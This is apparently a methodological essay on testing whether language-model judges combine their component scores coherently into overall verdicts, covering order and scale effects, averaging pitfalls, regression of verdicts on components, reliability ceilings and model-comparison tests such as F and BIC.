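When one call asks for both the verdict and the component scores, the model can choose scores to fit a verdict it has already given, or calculate the verdict from scores it has already given. Zhang and colleagues studied a similar choice of order with written comments. In seven of eight settings, a larger model that checked the replies found that the comment supported the verdict more often when the judge gave its yes or no first. This isn't evidence that the comments gave the real reasons for the verdicts, since each comment was written after its verdict. Many current models also use hidden reasoning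 before they reply, so they may not settle their answers in the order they write them.

The order of the criteria also affects the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six judges score stories and summaries on several criteria in one call, and moved each criterion through every position in the list. Position made a statistically significant difference in 58 of 60 tests. On a five-point scale, the gap between a criterion's best and worst position averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points, depending on the judge and the texts, and reached 0.80 in the worst case.

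Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, kept the answers, the criteria and the judge (GPT-5-mini) fixed and changed only the numerical scale. After conversion to a range of 0 to 100, 14.2% of scores differed by more than ten points from those on a 0–5 scale. The share was highest, at 24.0%, for an unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48. Asking for a mark out of 100 instead of 5 changed 5% to 9% of scores by more than ten points on five sets of questions, and 24.2% on a sixth, which tests whether answers follow instructions. Some of this is presumably variation between runs. But a tester who asks for component marks out of 5 and an overall mark out of 100 may find a gap caused by the different scales rather than by how the model combines its judgments.

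Rounding alone can create a gap. Suppose a judge's unrounded marks are 7.6, 7.6, 7.6 and 6.6, and it correctly averages them to 7.35. If it reports whole numbers, the tester sees 8, 8, 8 and 7, with an overall mark of 7. The reported parts average 7.75, so the gap is −0.75 even though the judge followed the rule exactly.

Rounding a probability to the nearest percent distorts its log-odds most near 0 and 1. A reported 1% may stand for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, a range of 1.11 in log-odds, which is wider than the gap in the tram example. For a reported 50%, the range is only 0.04.

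### Repeats and wordings

Repeating the same prompt shows how much a model's answer varies by chance, but not how much it depends on the wording. In Sunkavalli's audit, one or two runs were enough for a stable score, and further runs made it steadier without bringing it closer to the human marks. Rewording the scoring guide barely changed the judges' ranking from most to least severe in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order) but changed it considerably in English (0.56).

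In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues varied the order in which the prompt described the five possible scores and averaged each judge's scores over ten orders, which improved the correlation with human ratings. Averaging over three orders achieved 70% of that improvement and five achieved 87%, while repeating a single order ten times achieved only 8%. The judges ran with randomness switched off, so repeating an identical call changed the scores little. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions made scores steadier across prompts but barely improved the judge's ability to tell good texts from bad.

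A calculation shows how to divide a fixed budget. Suppose a model's answers, in log-odds, have a standard deviation of 0.4 between wordings and 0.3 between repeats of one wording. With W wordings and N calls in total, the standard error of the average is

√(0.4²/W + 0.3²/N)

For 12 calls, that is 0.41 with one wording repeated 12 times, 0.18 with six wordings used twice each, and 0.14 with 12 wordings used once. Using six wordings twice is slightly less precise than using 12 once, but it lets the tester separate the two kinds of variation, which is necessary to remove rewording noise from the gap.

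### Why averaging first gives the wrong gap

Averaging each answer across many samples before checking whether the answers fit together can mislead. Suppose we ask the model in a shared call for the probability that the council approves the tram line, the probability that the government pays if it does, and the probability of both. The model answers optimistically in one sample and pessimistically in the next.

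| | Approval | Payment, given approval | Both | Product of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Sample 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Each sample obeys the chain rule exactly, but the average verdict is 0.41 and the product of the average parts is 0.25. That gap is about 0.73 in log-odds, slightly larger than the tram line's original gap. The model is unstable, which is worth reporting, but it combined its probabilities correctly.

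The false gap has a simple source. For any two quantities a and b,

average of (a × b) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance measures how far a and b move together across samples. Here both are 0.4 above their averages in one sample and 0.4 below in the other, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the difference between 0.41 and 0.25. Averaging in log-odds still leaves a false gap, but with the opposite sign, because the verdict is 0.17 and the product is 0.25.

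Averaging can also hide real errors. If the parts are 0.5 and 0.5 in both samples, the chain rule requires a verdict of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in each. Verdicts of 0.35 and 0.15 both break the rule, but their average is 0.25. If the rule is a fixed weighted sum instead, averaging doesn't create a false gap, because the average of the sums equals the weighted sum of the averages. Opposite errors can still cancel, though.

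### Why voting first gives the wrong answer

Yes-or-no judgments have the same problem. Suppose a help-desk reply passes only if it is both correct and complete, and a judge evaluates it three times.

| | Correct? | Complete? | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sample 2 | yes | no | no |
| Sample 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every sample is consistent, yet by majority vote the reply is correct, is complete, and fails. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Their example, from earlier legal scholarship, is a court of three judges who must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. The votes follow the same pattern as the table. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the two premises and derives the conclusion,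 but not if it votes on the conclusion directly.

The conflict can be sharper with three conditions. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each rejects a different one of the three conditions for the sacrifice, so all three vote against it, even though a majority accepts every condition. List and Pettit also prove that any procedure that shares certain basic features with majority voting can turn consistent individual judgments into an inconsistent collective set.

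Unlike a court, which must settle on one answer, a tester checking whether the model is coherent doesn't have to decide which votes to override. The tester has to compute the gap, or check for a contradiction, within each sample, and should pool only the results.

### When the parts and the whole come from separate calls

If the tester asks for the verdict and the component judgments in separate calls, the answers aren't matched. Pairing the verdict from call 7 with a component judgment from call 12 could combine an optimistic verdict with pessimistic parts. A gap between the averages could then mean that the model combines its judgments badly, or only that it alternates between views that are each coherent.

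The tester can still work out how much of the gap alternation could explain. The covariance of two quantities can't exceed the product of their standard deviations in size, and the tester can measure those with separate calls. In the averaging example, both standard deviations are 0.4, so a mixture of coherent views could produce an average verdict anywhere from 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 to 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. An average verdict of 0.60 would be a real violation. If the component answers had standard deviations of only 0.05, the range would shrink to 0.25 ± 0.0025, so alternation could explain almost none of the gap.

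For yes-or-no answers, the Fréchet bounds provide the same check. If separate calls judge the reply correct two-thirds of the time and complete two-thirds of the time, a coherent model would pass it as both correct and complete in one-third to two-thirds of calls. A pass rate of 10% would fall outside that range. These limits apply to the model's long-run frequencies, so with only a few calls the tester must also allow for sampling error.

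A tester can also reduce the alternation by having the model write a short analysis of the case, without scores or probabilities, and attaching that text to every separate call in the set. The calls then share a starting point, so each set can serve as one sample, although a second analysis may produce different answers. The test measures the model's judgments given the analysis, which may differ from its judgments without one.

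### A recommended protocol

1. **Fix the rule and the questions before collecting any answers.** A tester who sees the answers first can always find a rule that fits. Give every prompt the same case text, definitions and deadlines.

2. **Use one familiar scale for the parts and the whole.** A mark from 0 to 10 with one decimal place is enough for most quality scores. Ask for probabilities to a tenth of a percentage point, and more finely for very rare events. This keeps differences between scales, and most of the rounding error, out of the gap.

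3. **Ask for each component and for the overall verdict in separate calls.** This is the main test, because the model can't make its answers agree, and it also reduces halo. It costs less than the number of calls suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges needed 4.9 times as many calls to judge criteria separately, but the bill rose only by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8.

4. **Run shared calls as well, half with the parts first and half with the verdict first.** If the gap exists in separate calls and disappears in shared ones, the model can apply the rule but doesn't hold a view that obeys it from one call to the next. If the component scores change with the order, at least some of them depend on what the model has already written. Rotate the list of criteria too, so that no criterion always benefits from its position.

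5. **Use about six wordings, twice each.** Different wordings reveal more than repeats of a single wording, and the second use of each shows how much of the variation is chance. Check that every wording asks the same question, because a change of meaning would look like noise.

6. **Collect the parts and the whole in the same period, from the same version of the model.** In Sunkavalli's audit one upgrade within a model family lowered scores by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. If the component scores had come from the old version and the overall scores from the new one, that shift would have looked like a gap.

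7. **Check that the component scores differ within cases.** Subtract each case's average from its scores, as Bannò and colleagues do. If almost nothing is left, halo may be producing the agreement, and the tester needs cases with clear strengths and weaknesses, such as a polite reply that gives the wrong answer.

8. **Compute the gap within each shared call or matched set, then pool the gaps.** Report both the average gap, which shows a consistent lean in one direction, and the average absolute gap, which doesn't let opposite errors cancel. For unmatched separate calls, compare the averages and report how much of the difference alternating views could explain.

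## Regressing the overall verdict on the component scores

If no binding rule determines the overall verdict from the component judgments, a tester can estimate one from the judge's own verdicts. A *free-weight model* is a regression that finds whatever weights on the component judgments best predict the overall verdict. It measures how closely the verdicts follow some fixed rule and gives each component a weight. Both results are hard to interpret, especially the weights.

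### Building the model

The data form a table with one row for each shared call or matched set of calls. For the help-desk judge, each row holds a reply's four component marks and its overall mark, so the reply from the beginning would be 9, 8, 9, 8 and 4. The linear form of the model is

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × clarity + b₄ × politeness + error

If b₁ is 0.5, among replies with the same marks on the other three components, an extra point for correctness goes with an extra half point overall.

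A polynomial form adds the square of each mark and the product of each pair. The squares allow for diminishing returns, and the products allow one mark to matter more when another is high. This form has 15 adjustable numbers with four components and 21 with five.

Adding terms never worsens the fit on the rows used for fitting, because the regression can set a useless weight to zero. R-squared should therefore be computed on cases held out of the fitting. In five-fold cross-validation, the tester splits the cases into five groups and predicts each group with an equation fitted to the other four. All the rows about one reply must stay in the same group, or the equation will be tested on replies already used to fit it in a different wording. R-squared on held-out cases can be negative, which means that guessing the mean would have worked better.

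Many judges choose between two replies instead of marking one. In that case each input is a comparison, coded +1 if the judge puts reply A ahead on a component, −1 if it puts B ahead, and 0 if neither. Logistic regression then predicts the probability that the judge chooses A overall:

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the comparisons, and s is the log-odds of choosing A. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1.5, politeness has a weight of 0.5, and b₀ is zero. If A is more correct and B is more polite, s is 1.0 and the predicted probability of A is 0.73. The usual measure of fit is the share of held-out choices the equation predicts correctly. The tester should compare that share with the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer, which would be 70% for a judge that picks A 70% of the time.

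### Rules that a weighted sum misses

A fitted weight is meaningful only if the equation has roughly the right form. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that weights depend on the chosen criteria, the scales and the assumption that component scores combine by addition, and that a veto needs a different kind of equation.

Suppose a judge's overall mark is always the lower of its marks for correctness and politeness. If politeness is the lower mark for every reply in a sample, the overall mark always equals the politeness mark. The regression then gives politeness a weight of 1 and correctness a weight of 0, with a perfect R-squared. A reader would conclude that correctness doesn't affect the overall mark, but it would determine the mark for a polite reply that is wrong.

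Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, consider all rules under which a higher component score never lowers the overall score. They prove that for some of these rules, the best linear equation does about as badly as random guessing, and so do some more flexible equations. They also prove that an unbalanced sample can make the regression reverse the true order of importance of two criteria.

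Their alternative assumes only that raising a component score never lowers the overall rating, and it moves toward a weighted sum when that predicts held-out cases better. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, it removed up to 69% of the linear fit's error that a better equation could remove. But that error was small compared with the noise in the ratings, so the two methods predicted individual ratings about equally well. A weighted sum can therefore predict ratings well and still misrepresent the rule behind them.

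### Schematic adherence on Arena-Hard Auto

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) fitted both forms to judges' verdicts on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions taken from a website where people compare chatbots. The judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gives an overall verdict in the same call. The researchers score each of the six verdicts from 1 to 5, using five levels that range from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

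They define *schematic adherence* as the R-squared of the linear or the polynomial equation, whichever is larger.

| Judge | Linear R-squared | Polynomial R-squared | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
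| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

Most pairs of criteria also had rank correlations above 0.93, so the five scores carried little more information than one. All four judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so the table doesn't show how current models behave.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many popular judges "fail to implement rubrics as instructed". That conclusion is doubtful because the judge was instructed to consider how much each criterion should count for each task and field of knowledge. A judge that followed this instruction would weight the criteria differently for a coding question and a request for a poem, but the regression equation has only one set of weights.

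Suppose the overall verdict equals the correctness score on half the questions and the style score on the other half, and that the two scores have the same mean and spread. If they correlate at r, the best single linear equation explains (1 + r)/2 of the verdict's variance. That is 50% when the scores are uncorrelated, even though the judge did what the prompt asked, and 96.5% when they correlate at 0.93. Changing weights can therefore explain little of the shortfall if the criteria correlate at 0.93 across individual judgments, but could explain much of it if they do so only in the average scores of the models being compared.

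Failed extractions are another possible cause. When the researchers' script couldn't find a score in the judge's reply, it recorded a tie. This happened with only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's criterion scores, but with 33.1% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety scores. For DeepSeek without reasoning, it happened with 13.5% of criterion scores in one setting and 16.7% in another.

Suppose a judge follows a weighted sum exactly, and the script then turns a random 15% of its overall verdicts into ties. R-squared falls from 1 to 0.85 if the verdicts center on a tie, and to 0.74 if they average one point away from a tie with a standard deviation of one point. Neither drop is nearly large enough to explain an R-squared of 0.1. The failure rates for DeepSeek are also nearly the same on all five criteria, which suggests that the script usually lost the whole reply. That would leave a row with a tie in every column,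 which fits any weighted average.

The study also calculates R-squared on the same judgments it used to fit the equations, which favors the judges. The polynomial equation always has the higher R-squared because it includes every term in the linear one. With 500 questions and about ten models, though, 15 useless extra terms would add only about 0.003. The gains of 0.022 to 0.037 therefore look real, but they are small, so simple curves and interactions between criteria account for little of what the weighted sum misses.

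### Why the fit becomes nearly perfect after Elo conversion

Arena-Hard Auto converts the judgments into Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players. It counts a strong preference as three wins and gives each model the rating that best accounts for its wins and losses. When Feuer and colleagues ran the regression on the converted scores, R-squared rose to 0.998 for the linear equation and 1.000 for the polynomial one. They argue that the conversion hides how uncertain the judgments are.

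Averaging alone could have a similar effect. Suppose differences between models account for 10% of the variance in single verdicts, and independent chance variation accounts for the other 90%. Averaging over 500 questions divides the chance variance by 500, leaving it at less than 2% of the variance in the models' averages. The ranking of models can therefore be steady even if each verdict is mostly noise. Averaging doesn't help someone who relies on a single verdict, and it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

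If each model supplies one row, the regression has only about a dozen rows, and a polynomial with 21 coefficients can fit any dozen ratings perfectly. We would then learn nothing about the judge from the polynomial's R-squared of 1.000.

### The ceiling that noise puts on R-squared

Chance variation in the overall verdict also counts as a departure from the rule. Suppose a tester asks a judge for overall marks on 200 replies, then asks again in new conversations, and the two sets of marks correlate at 0.7. We can treat each mark as the sum of a stable part that is the same both times and a chance part that varies. The chance parts are unrelated, so the correlation equals the stable part's share of the variance, 70%.

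Component scores from other calls can predict the stable part of a mark but not the chance part. The chance part here is 30% of the variance, so even a perfect equation can't be expected to have an R-squared above 0.7. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) gives the same limit for correlations, which is the square root of the reliability (here √0.7 ≈ 0.84). It adds that a finite sample will sometimes exceed the limit by chance.

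A repeat correlation of 0.7 is not unusually low. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* follows psychologists' convention that reliability above 0.7 is acceptable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score answers to 29 questions 50 times each. The reliability of a single score was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. But in Sunkavalli's essay audit, the variance between repeat runs was only 1,877, while the variance between essays scored by the same judge was about 18,000. That implies a ceiling on R-squared of about 0.91, so variation between runs would not explain a much lower R-squared on those essays.

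Repeating a fixed prompt can set the ceiling too high because it leaves out the effect of wording. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge gave each of 20 responses the same score on two occasions. A tester would calculate a ceiling of 1 from those repeats, even though rewording the prompt might have changed the scores. The correlation between verdicts from different wordings is a safer ceiling.

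The limit applies only when the verdict and the component scores come from separate calls. In a shared call, a judge that happens to start out lenient may raise all its scores together, so the component scores also predict the chance part of the verdict. This may be one reason GPT-4o-mini's R-squared of 0.738 on Arena-Hard Auto is higher than its reliability of 0.575 in the other study, although the tasks also differed. The shared call also makes DeepSeek's low figures harder to dismiss as noise, since its component scores were in its context when it gave the verdict.

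Averaging k verdicts on each reply raises the ceiling on R-squared from r, the repeat correlation, to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.70, averaging four verdicts raises the ceiling to 0.90. The tester should average the component scores too, because noise in them also lowers R-squared.

### Calling the unexplained share bias

In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) propose treating the unexplained share as a judge's "implicit bias". They calculate √(1 − R²), which is about 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, and combine it with other measures of bias. They then compress the judge's scores and add random noise, so that biases of the measured size are unlikely to change the results by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores keep a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

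Their paper describes √(1 − R²) as a fraction of variance, but it is a ratio of standard deviations. The fraction of variance is 1 − R², which is 0.26 for GPT-4o-mini. More seriously, the unexplained share isn't all bias. Suppose the ceiling is 0.7 and R² on separate calls is 0.5. The equation then explains 50% of the variance, chance accounts for 30%, and only 20% is a stable departure from the equation. That 20% may still include legitimate changes of weight from one question to another. The proposal measures chance variation by running each judge five times, but it includes that variation in the estimate of bias instead of subtracting it.

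Kitch and Shah apply a similar method to human reviewers. They fit one rule that predicts the overall rating from the criterion scores in reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and treat any difference between a reviewer's rating and the predicted one as bias. Under a simplified model of the conference's decisions, removing these differences would change nearly 16% of the decisions. Some reviewers whose ratings differed from the rule may have had good reasons to weigh the criteria differently for a particular paper.

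### JudgeProfile

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that avoids several of these problems. The researchers collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and had 21 judges say which response in each pair was better. They also asked the judges which response had *more* of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy, but not which was better on that attribute. They asked about each attribute in a separate call and repeated the call with the responses in the opposite order, making 182.7 million calls in total. If the two orders gave different answers, they recorded a zero for that comparison.

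They then fitted a logistic regression to each judge's overall choices. The main results cover 19 judges and exclude the two smallest models, because those two picked whichever response came second about 80% of the time. In five-fold cross-validation, the regressions predicted 82.2% of choices on average, from 71.8% for the weakest judge to 87.0% for Gemma-4-31B.

It is hard to say how far 82% is from the maximum, because each judge gave its overall verdict only once and in only one order. If a judge reverses a random 10% of its verdicts in each round, two rounds will agree 82% of the time, and no equation can predict more than 90% of the verdicts.

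The weights were stable within each judge. The researchers fitted the equation separately to two halves of the data and corrected for the smaller samples, which gave reliabilities between 0.911 and 0.986. Weights from different judges correlated at 0.609 on average. In a simulation where every judge had the same true weights, estimation error lowered the correlation only to 0.944, so most of the difference between judges is real. The difference also remained when the researchers used the majority answer on each attribute as the input to every equation. The correlation was then 0.575, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 82.0%.

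Cao and colleagues conclude that judges often see the same qualities in a response but weigh them differently. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that both had answered the same way in both orders. This result depends on excluding inconsistent answers. When only the first order was used, two judges agreed on attributes no more often than on the overall winner (76.5% against 76.7%). Agreement was also much lower on some of the most important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

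The researchers also selected cases where two judges gave consistent answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. They may have weighted the attributes differently, but noise could also explain the disagreement. Two judges with identical views would disagree about as often if each reversed a random 8% of its verdicts.

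### Reweighting a judge's component judgments

Cao and colleagues reused each judge's existing attribute judgments and fitted new weights to reference labels, most of which recorded which response people had preferred. They fitted separate weights for each dataset on three quarters of its pairs and tested them on the rest. Agreement with the labels rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.48% for their own verdicts to 71.97% with the new weights. One dataset had style differences that made its labels unusually easy to predict, but the average gain without it was still 3.99 points.

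With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting also beat fine-tuning (further training of the model itself) on all four judges in that comparison. Fine-tuning was better on three of the four when it used all the labels, possibly because it can learn rules that no weighted sum can express. On three judges, writing the six most important attributes into the prompt worked less well than reweighting the same six, and on the fourth it worked about equally well.

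The improvement shows that the component judgments contain information that the overall verdicts don't fully reflect. It isn't evidence that the judges are incoherent, because the new weights reproduce the priorities behind the labels, not the judges' own. Choosing the wordier response matches the labels 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another, so part of the gain comes from fitting the preferences in each dataset's labels. The reweighted verdict also uses 174 calls per pair, while the judge's own verdict uses one.

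### Why single weights mean little

Quite different weights can produce similar predictions, which is a reason for caution about weights. In another of the study's experiments, the researchers replaced each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B and kept the judge's own attribute judgments. Although weights differ considerably between judges, the equations' accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%. Replacing the attribute judgments and keeping the weights lowered it to 73.9%, but the two swaps aren't equally large changes, so they don't show whether weights or attribute judgments matter more.

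This happens when components overlap, which statisticians call collinearity. Suppose the help-desk judge's marks for correctness and completeness never differ by more than a point. Then an equation with weights of 0.7 and 0.1 and another with weights of 0.1 and 0.7 will give predictions that differ by at most 0.6 points, and usually by much less. The regression can estimate that the two weights add up to about 0.8, but how it divides that total will depend on a few unusual replies.

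Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, give a real example of overlapping component scores from a university computer science course. Three models scored 3,041 student answers on coverage, reasoning and terminology, and the scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.99. The researchers used each model's three scores to predict the human instructor's grade, so their regression doesn't show how the models reached their own totals. But a regression predicting those totals would have the same highly correlated inputs.

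The usual measure of overlap is the *variance inflation factor*, 1/(1 − R²), where R² comes from predicting one component from the others. For coverage and reasoning it ranged from 14 to 45, far above the conventional limit of 5. Qwen's coverage score had a factor of 44.6, which means that the other two scores predict 97.8% of its variance and that the standard error of its weight is 6.7 times as large as it would be if the scores were unrelated.

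With DeepSeek's scores, the weights were 1.08 for coverage, 0.18 for reasoning and −0.12 for terminology. The terminology score by itself correlates at 0.65 with the instructor's grade. Its negative weight describes only the small part of the score that the other two scores don't already predict, much as in Hoffman's example of an input that gets a negative weight even if the rater never saw it. The weight therefore doesn't show that the instructor marked students down for using terms correctly. It is also statistically significant, so a large sample doesn't protect against this misreading.

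Weights are also hard to estimate from small samples. Chen and colleagues, whose participants rated about 21 answers each, found that people differed in their priorities but that estimates of any one person's weights reproduced poorly. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* used at most four comparisons to narrow down the weights of each of 80 evaluators. In 3,269 later comparisons, one response was ahead on some components and behind on none, so it could be predicted to win without using weights. That prediction was wrong 23 times. Using the weights allowed predictions in 110 more comparisons but raised the number of wrong predictions from 23 to 39.

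It is safer to report the combined weight of overlapping components, or to remove a component and measure how much the held-out R-squared falls. A tester who needs separate weights should add cases where the component scores differ, such as replies that are correct but incomplete.

### Why studies report both very low and very high fits

R-squared values in this literature run from below 0.1 to above 0.99, and much of that range comes from differences in what the studies fitted. The highest values often occur when someone calculated the overall score from the component scores. *Autorubric* regressed teaching assistants' grades on the rubric items they had ticked. On three exam questions, R-squared was between 0.985 and 0.994 because the rubric fixed the points for each item and the regression recovered them. On a fourth question, it was 0.542. The assistants had given full marks to 13 answers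 to that question without ticking any individual criteria and had adjusted 17% of the grades by hand, so the low value reflects how they recorded their grades at least as much as how they judged the answers.

R-squared also depends heavily on how much the cases vary in quality. Suppose a judge's overall marks always differ from the fitted equation by about half a point. If the replies range from terrible to excellent, so that the equation's predictions have a standard deviation of 2 points, R-squared is 0.94. If all the replies are decent and the standard deviation is half a point, R-squared is 0.50. The judge is equally consistent in both samples, so a study should report the typical error in points along with R-squared.

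Halo also raises the fit, because when all of a judge's scores follow one general impression, the overall score is easy to predict from the others. Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?*, report values from 0.755 to 0.934 for summaries, dialogues and essays, but these values alone don't show that the judges built their overall scores from the parts. Asking for everything in one call, averaging over many questions, or fitting many terms to few rows can also raise R-squared. Separate calls, noisy verdicts, failed extractions and weights that change with the question all lower it. An R-squared of 0.6 could therefore come from a judge that follows one rule almost as closely as its noise allows, or from a judge with very stable verdicts that depend heavily on something outside the list of components.

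## Comparing a fixed-rule model with freer models

A high R-squared from a free-weight model doesn't prove that a judge follows the rule in its prompt, because the model can fit any weights. Suppose the rule for the help-desk judge is to average its four marks, but its overall mark is actually 0.7 times the correctness mark plus 0.1 times each of the others. The regression recovers those weights, and its R-squared is 1. Yet a reply with 4 for correctness and 9 for everything else gets 5.5 overall, while the stated rule gives 7.75.

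Testing the stated rule requires a *fixed-rule model*, which imposes the rule and leaves no weights to estimate. Its predictions will almost never be perfect, because verdicts are noisy. The tester therefore compares it with freer models to see how much better they predict and which kind of freedom accounts for the improvement.

### A ladder of models

The tester can fit five models to the same verdicts, each with more freedom than the one before.

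1. The overall verdict equals the implied verdict, apart from random error.
2. The overall verdict equals a + b × the implied verdict. A gain here means that the judge weighs the parts in the right proportions but reports the whole on a different scale. If a is −1 and b is 1, the overall mark is a point too harsh throughout. If b is 0.5, overall marks are only half as spread out as they should be.
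3. Each component has its own weight. A gain means that some components count for more, relative to the others, than the rule allows.
4. The weights are free and the model includes interactions, such as correctness × politeness. A gain means that the effect of one component depends on another, as it would if a very low mark for correctness canceled the credit for politeness.
5. The model also includes features that should not matter, such as the length of the text or the name of its author. A gain suggests that something outside the list of components affects the verdict.

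If the rule is a weighted sum, the models are nested, meaning each contains the previous one as a special case. A freer model always fits at least as well, so a better fit is evidence for it only if the gain exceeds what chance would produce.

The fifth model can find problems that reliability statistics miss. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated scores from three language models and three human raters for 120 requests written by learners of English, and gave only the language models a preference for long answers. The models' average correlated at 0.88 with the human average, and repeated runs agreed closely. The bias appeared only when Kishore regressed the difference between the two averages on length. The models gave an extra 0.23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each standard deviation of length.

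A coherence test uses the implied verdict instead of the human average, so it is less sensitive to length bias. If length raises the component scores and the overall score by the same amount, its effect cancels out of the gap between the implied and overall verdicts. The fifth model detects only the effect of length on the overall verdict beyond its effect on the component scores.

### The product rule in logarithms

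The chain rule for the tram line multiplies three probabilities, but a regression adds its terms. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln P(A and B and C) = ln P(A) + ln P(B given A) + ln P(C given A and B)

For the tram line, the right side is −0.511 − 0.693 − 0.357 = −1.561, which is the logarithm of 0.21. The model's verdict of 0.35 has a logarithm of −1.050. The difference of 0.511 means that the verdict is 1.67 times the product. (Log-odds remain a good scale for reporting the gap, but the log-odds of the components don't add up to the log-odds of the product.)

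Taking logarithms also removes the false gap that comes from averaging probabilities across samples. If the logs add up in every sample, their averages add up too, even when the verdict and the components come from unmatched calls. An answer of exactly 0 has no logarithm, which is another reason to ask for the probabilities of rare events to several decimal places.

Now suppose the model judges 200 planned tram lines. The free-weight equation is

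ln(verdict) = b₀ + b₁ ln P(A) + b₂ ln P(B given A) + b₃ ln P(C given A and B) + error

The chain rule requires an intercept, b₀, of 0 and slopes b₁, b₂ and b₃ of 1. The fixed-rule model imposes all four values, so it has nothing to estimate. Suppose its residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of its squared errors, is 60, while the free-weight model's RSS is 40.

The F-test compares the improvement per freed coefficient with the error that remains:

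F = [(60 − 40)/4] / [40/(200 − 4)] = 5/0.204 = 24.5

If the model's verdicts followed the chain rule except for random error, F would usually be near 1 and would exceed 2.4 only 5% of the time. The observed value of 24.5 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes a model for each adjustable coefficient. With normally distributed errors, it equals n ln(RSS/n) + k ln(n), where n is the number of cases and k is the number of adjustable coefficients. The fixed-rule model has a BIC of 200 × ln(0.3) = −240.8, and the free-weight model has a BIC of 200 × ln(0.2) + 4 × ln(200) = −300.7. The difference is about 60, and by convention a difference above 10 is very strong evidence for the model with the lower BIC, here the free-weight model.

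Neither number measures the size of the violation. The fixed-rule model's typical (root-mean-square) error is √0.3 = 0.55, so its predictions are typically wrong by a factor of 1.73. The factor is 1.56 for the free-weight model. The evidence against the rule is overwhelming, but freeing the weights improves predictions only moderately.

The rest of the ladder shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose the other models give these results:

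| Model | Coefficients | RSS | BIC above the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied verdict exactly | 0 | 60 | 60.7 |
| Shifted and rescaled | 2 | 42 | 0 |
| Free weights | 4 | 40 | 0.8 |
| With three interactions | 7 | 39.5 | 14.2 |
| With length of the briefing | 8 | 39.4 | 19.0 |

Shifting and rescaling accounts for 18 of the 20 points of improvement. The model's verdicts therefore depend on the three components in roughly the right proportions but are on the wrong scale. A tester who compared only the exact rule with free weights would have missed this and might have looked for a neglected component.

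### Which comparison to use

The methods can disagree. In the table, the F-test for moving from the second model to the third gives 4.9, above its 5% threshold of 3.0, while the second model has a slightly better BIC. The choice of method should depend on the kind of verdict and the purpose.

The F-test suits numerical verdicts with errors of similar size throughout the range. It should test all the coefficients together, because an intercept that is too low can partly make up for a slope that is too high. Jan and Shieh (2019), in *Sample size calculations for model validation in linear regression analysis*, show how to plan the number of cases for such a joint test. With a single component and a rule that holds on average, the test's power depends on

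number of cases × (error in the slope)² × variance of the component / variance of the errors

If the component varies half as much from case to case, the tester needs four times as many cases to detect the same wrong slope. Each tram line is one case, so 200 lines with twelve wordings of each question are still 200 cases. Treating them as 2,400 independent cases would make F far too large.

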